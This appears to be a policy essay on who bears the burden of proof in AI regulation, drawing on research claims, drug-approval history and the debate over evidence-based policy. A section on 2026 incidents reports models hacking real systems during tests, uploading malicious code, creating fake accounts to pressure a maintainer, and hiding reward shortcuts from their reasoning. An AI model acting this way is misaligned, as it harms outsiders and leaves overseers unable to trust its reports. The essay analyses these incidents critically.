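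By November 2026, METR had much stronger evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The slowdown METR measured in its early 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the trial remains a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

A claim about scientific discovery held up much worse. The MIT doctoral student's paper that Piper called a fraud came out in November 2024 and concerned an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. It seemed to be the evidence that advocates of faster development needed, because it reported discoveries in a real laboratory instead of test scores. Six months later, after a confidential review, MIT disowned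 the paper. The university's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that it should be "withdrawn from public discourse". AI may still help scientists find materials, but this paper is not evidence that it does.

Skeptics also cite a poorly supported number. In July 2025, the MIT Media Lab's Project NANDA reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return on their generative AI spending (Virtualization Review, *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'*, 2025). The claim spread as "95 percent of AI projects fail", and investors took it as a verdict on AI as a whole, but Fortune (2025) says that is not quite what the report found.

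The MIT NANDA report hardly explains how it arrived at its 95 percent failure rate. BigDATAwire points out that the report counted a pilot project as a failure if it didn't produce sustained profits, even if the company benefited in other ways. The report also says that about 67 percent of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 percent of those that companies built themselves. Those figures are consistent with a 95 percent failure rate only if most of the deployed projects also failed. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the critic Werbach, who wants MIT NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. Many companies probably did get little from their first AI projects, but the 95 percent figure is not a sound basis for discounting AI's promised benefits.

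### What the incidents of 2026 show about catastrophe

In January 2026, Barnett could write that models behaved well in nearly all their conversations with users. Later that year, several companies disclosed model behavior that was harder to dismiss.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned and reckless but found no attempt to hide it in these cases.

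The UK AI Security Institute reported a more troubling case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test with the usual safeguards turned off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

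Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training mistake that bears on whether developers would notice bad behavior. One run penalized a model for writing in its reasoning that it was taking shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

These incidents are good evidence that present training can produce models that attack strangers, and that a model's account of its own behavior can be unreliable. They weaken Barnett's claim that the worry about hidden misalignment has almost no support. But they don't show that a model has long-term aims, or that one could keep control of anything for long. They also came mostly from tests that gave models unusual freedom, so we can't infer from them how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

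How much the incidents should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely the incidents are if developers will eventually lose control of AI than if they won't. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent chance that developers will lose control. If the incidents are twice as likely in that case, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. If they are only 10 percent more likely, it should rise to about 5.5 percent. Both ratios are invented, and people who disagree about AI risk will mostly disagree about which is closer to the truth.

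The absence of a catastrophe so far isn't very reassuring either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, there would be a 39 percent chance of nine successes in a row. Past safety is even weaker evidence for AI, because the systems keep getting more powerful.

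### Should the standards be equal?

People use "standard of evidence" for two different things. One is how carefully we estimate a probability, and the other is how high the probability must be before we act. There is a good reason for the second to vary. Suppose C is the loss from restricting AI when it would have been safe, and L is the loss from leaving it alone when a restriction would have prevented a disaster. Restricting it has the better expected result if the probability of disaster is greater than

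C / (C + L)

The same rule can require different levels of certainty, depending on how bad each mistake would be. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only if it is more than 91 percent sure. If missing a fire is 1,000 times as bad as leaving the building for nothing, people should leave even when the chance of a fire is only 0.1 percent.

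Extinction is irreversible and affects everyone, so L is enormous, and a government may be right to act on a low probability, but the size of L doesn't raise that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a common scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they assign zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to give the top of their range. If the government also acts at a low threshold, it allows for the same danger twice.

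Holding benefits and risks to the same standard also means counting small chances of large benefits. Someone who thinks a 1 percent chance of extinction deserves attention can't dismiss a 1 percent chance of ending aging just because the chance is small.

Barnett argues for a "presumption of liberty" because innovation has lifted billions out of poverty and restrictions require coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions.

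The presumption of liberty is a good argument against a government that wants to ban an activity because it might harm the people who choose it. It is weaker when the activity endangers people who never agreed to it. A company that launched superintelligence would impose a risk on eight billion people, based on the controversial belief that the launch is safe enough. But a ban would also impose a loss on patients whom the technology might have saved. Each side can accuse the other of imposing on people without their consent, so the presumption of liberty can't settle which side bears the burden of proof.

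A rule that takes away more freedom should need more evidence to support it. For example, making a company register a powerful model needs much less justification than a worldwide ban on building one.

Barnett also argues that cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer through use, and says he can't think of a case in which caution before a momentous change was clearly right in hindsight. Damage to the ozone layer is a possible example. Casper and colleagues quote historians who say that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Accidents could also lead to safer cars because engineers survived to study them.

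Claims that caution does harm need evidence too. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that societies have typically blocked big changes indefinitely instead of slowing them down. A commenter replied that the evidence comes from individual regions, which could see what they were missing because the rest of the world went ahead. A worldwide pause would provide no such comparison.

### The example of drug law

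In the United States, the burden of proof for new medicines falls on drug companies. After a liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety evidence. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962, Congress also required companies to show, with well-controlled studies, that a drug works.

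The law puts the burden of proof on a drug's maker because the maker wants to expose people to the drug. It requires proof of effectiveness because even a small risk isn't worth taking for a drug that does nothing. The acceptable risk depends on the benefit, so the FDA may approve a cancer drug with side effects that it wouldn't allow in a headache pill.

Drug developers require less evidence of harm than of benefit before they act. A company needs large trials to show that its drug works, but a few bad results can be enough to end development. The company Schrödinger ended its trial of SGR-2921 after two deaths, without waiting for a statistically significant difference. This makes sense because wrongly stopping a drug loses one candidate among many, while wrongly approving one can harm thousands of people before anyone notices.

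If the same law applied to AI, companies couldn't justify a risk by pointing to cures that nobody has found. That rule would be reasonable for an AI product sold with a specific medical claim, such as software that reads scans. But it would be close to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because nobody can show that a system cures aging before the system exists. Drug companies can begin with a small dose in a few volunteers, who accept the risk for themselves, but a small trial offers little protection against a system that could escape its developers' control.

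The drug approval system also does harm by delaying treatments, as Amodei and Teslo both complain. It partly offsets this harm by letting some dying patients take unapproved drugs. An AI company can't make the same exception for people who are willing to accept the risk, because everyone else would be exposed to it too.

### "Evidence-based" AI policy

The dispute over the burden of proof now centers on the phrase "evidence-based". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Politicians made similar arguments against a California AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year.

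Casper and colleagues reply that setting the standard of evidence too high can stop people from getting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also harder to measure, and companies that might face regulation pay for much of the research. A review of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they stressed performance far more than ethics or users' rights, so existing research may favor the benefits.

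The three researchers compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent years calling for more research while people died. They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it gave no details. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. Another of the 17, Emma Pierson, has since said she would risk waiting longer for a cancer cure, so calling for evidence doesn't always mean wanting faster AI development.

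Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

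This removes much of the disagreement, since Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, and applied its high standard only to highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues think the group was too vague about what regulators should do. They list 15 measures and admit that these could lead to stricter rules later, but only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Their list doesn't settle whether to allow a launch when the evidence is still poor. The paperwork is also a burden, especially for smaller companies.

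Nearly all of the 15 measures concern risks. The main exception is a requirement to report how people use models after release and what effects the models have, which could cover benefits too. A similar requirement would suit companies that oppose a rule by arguing that it would delay cures. Regulators could require them to publish how many drug candidates their systems have produced, how many have failed in trials, and how long each step took.
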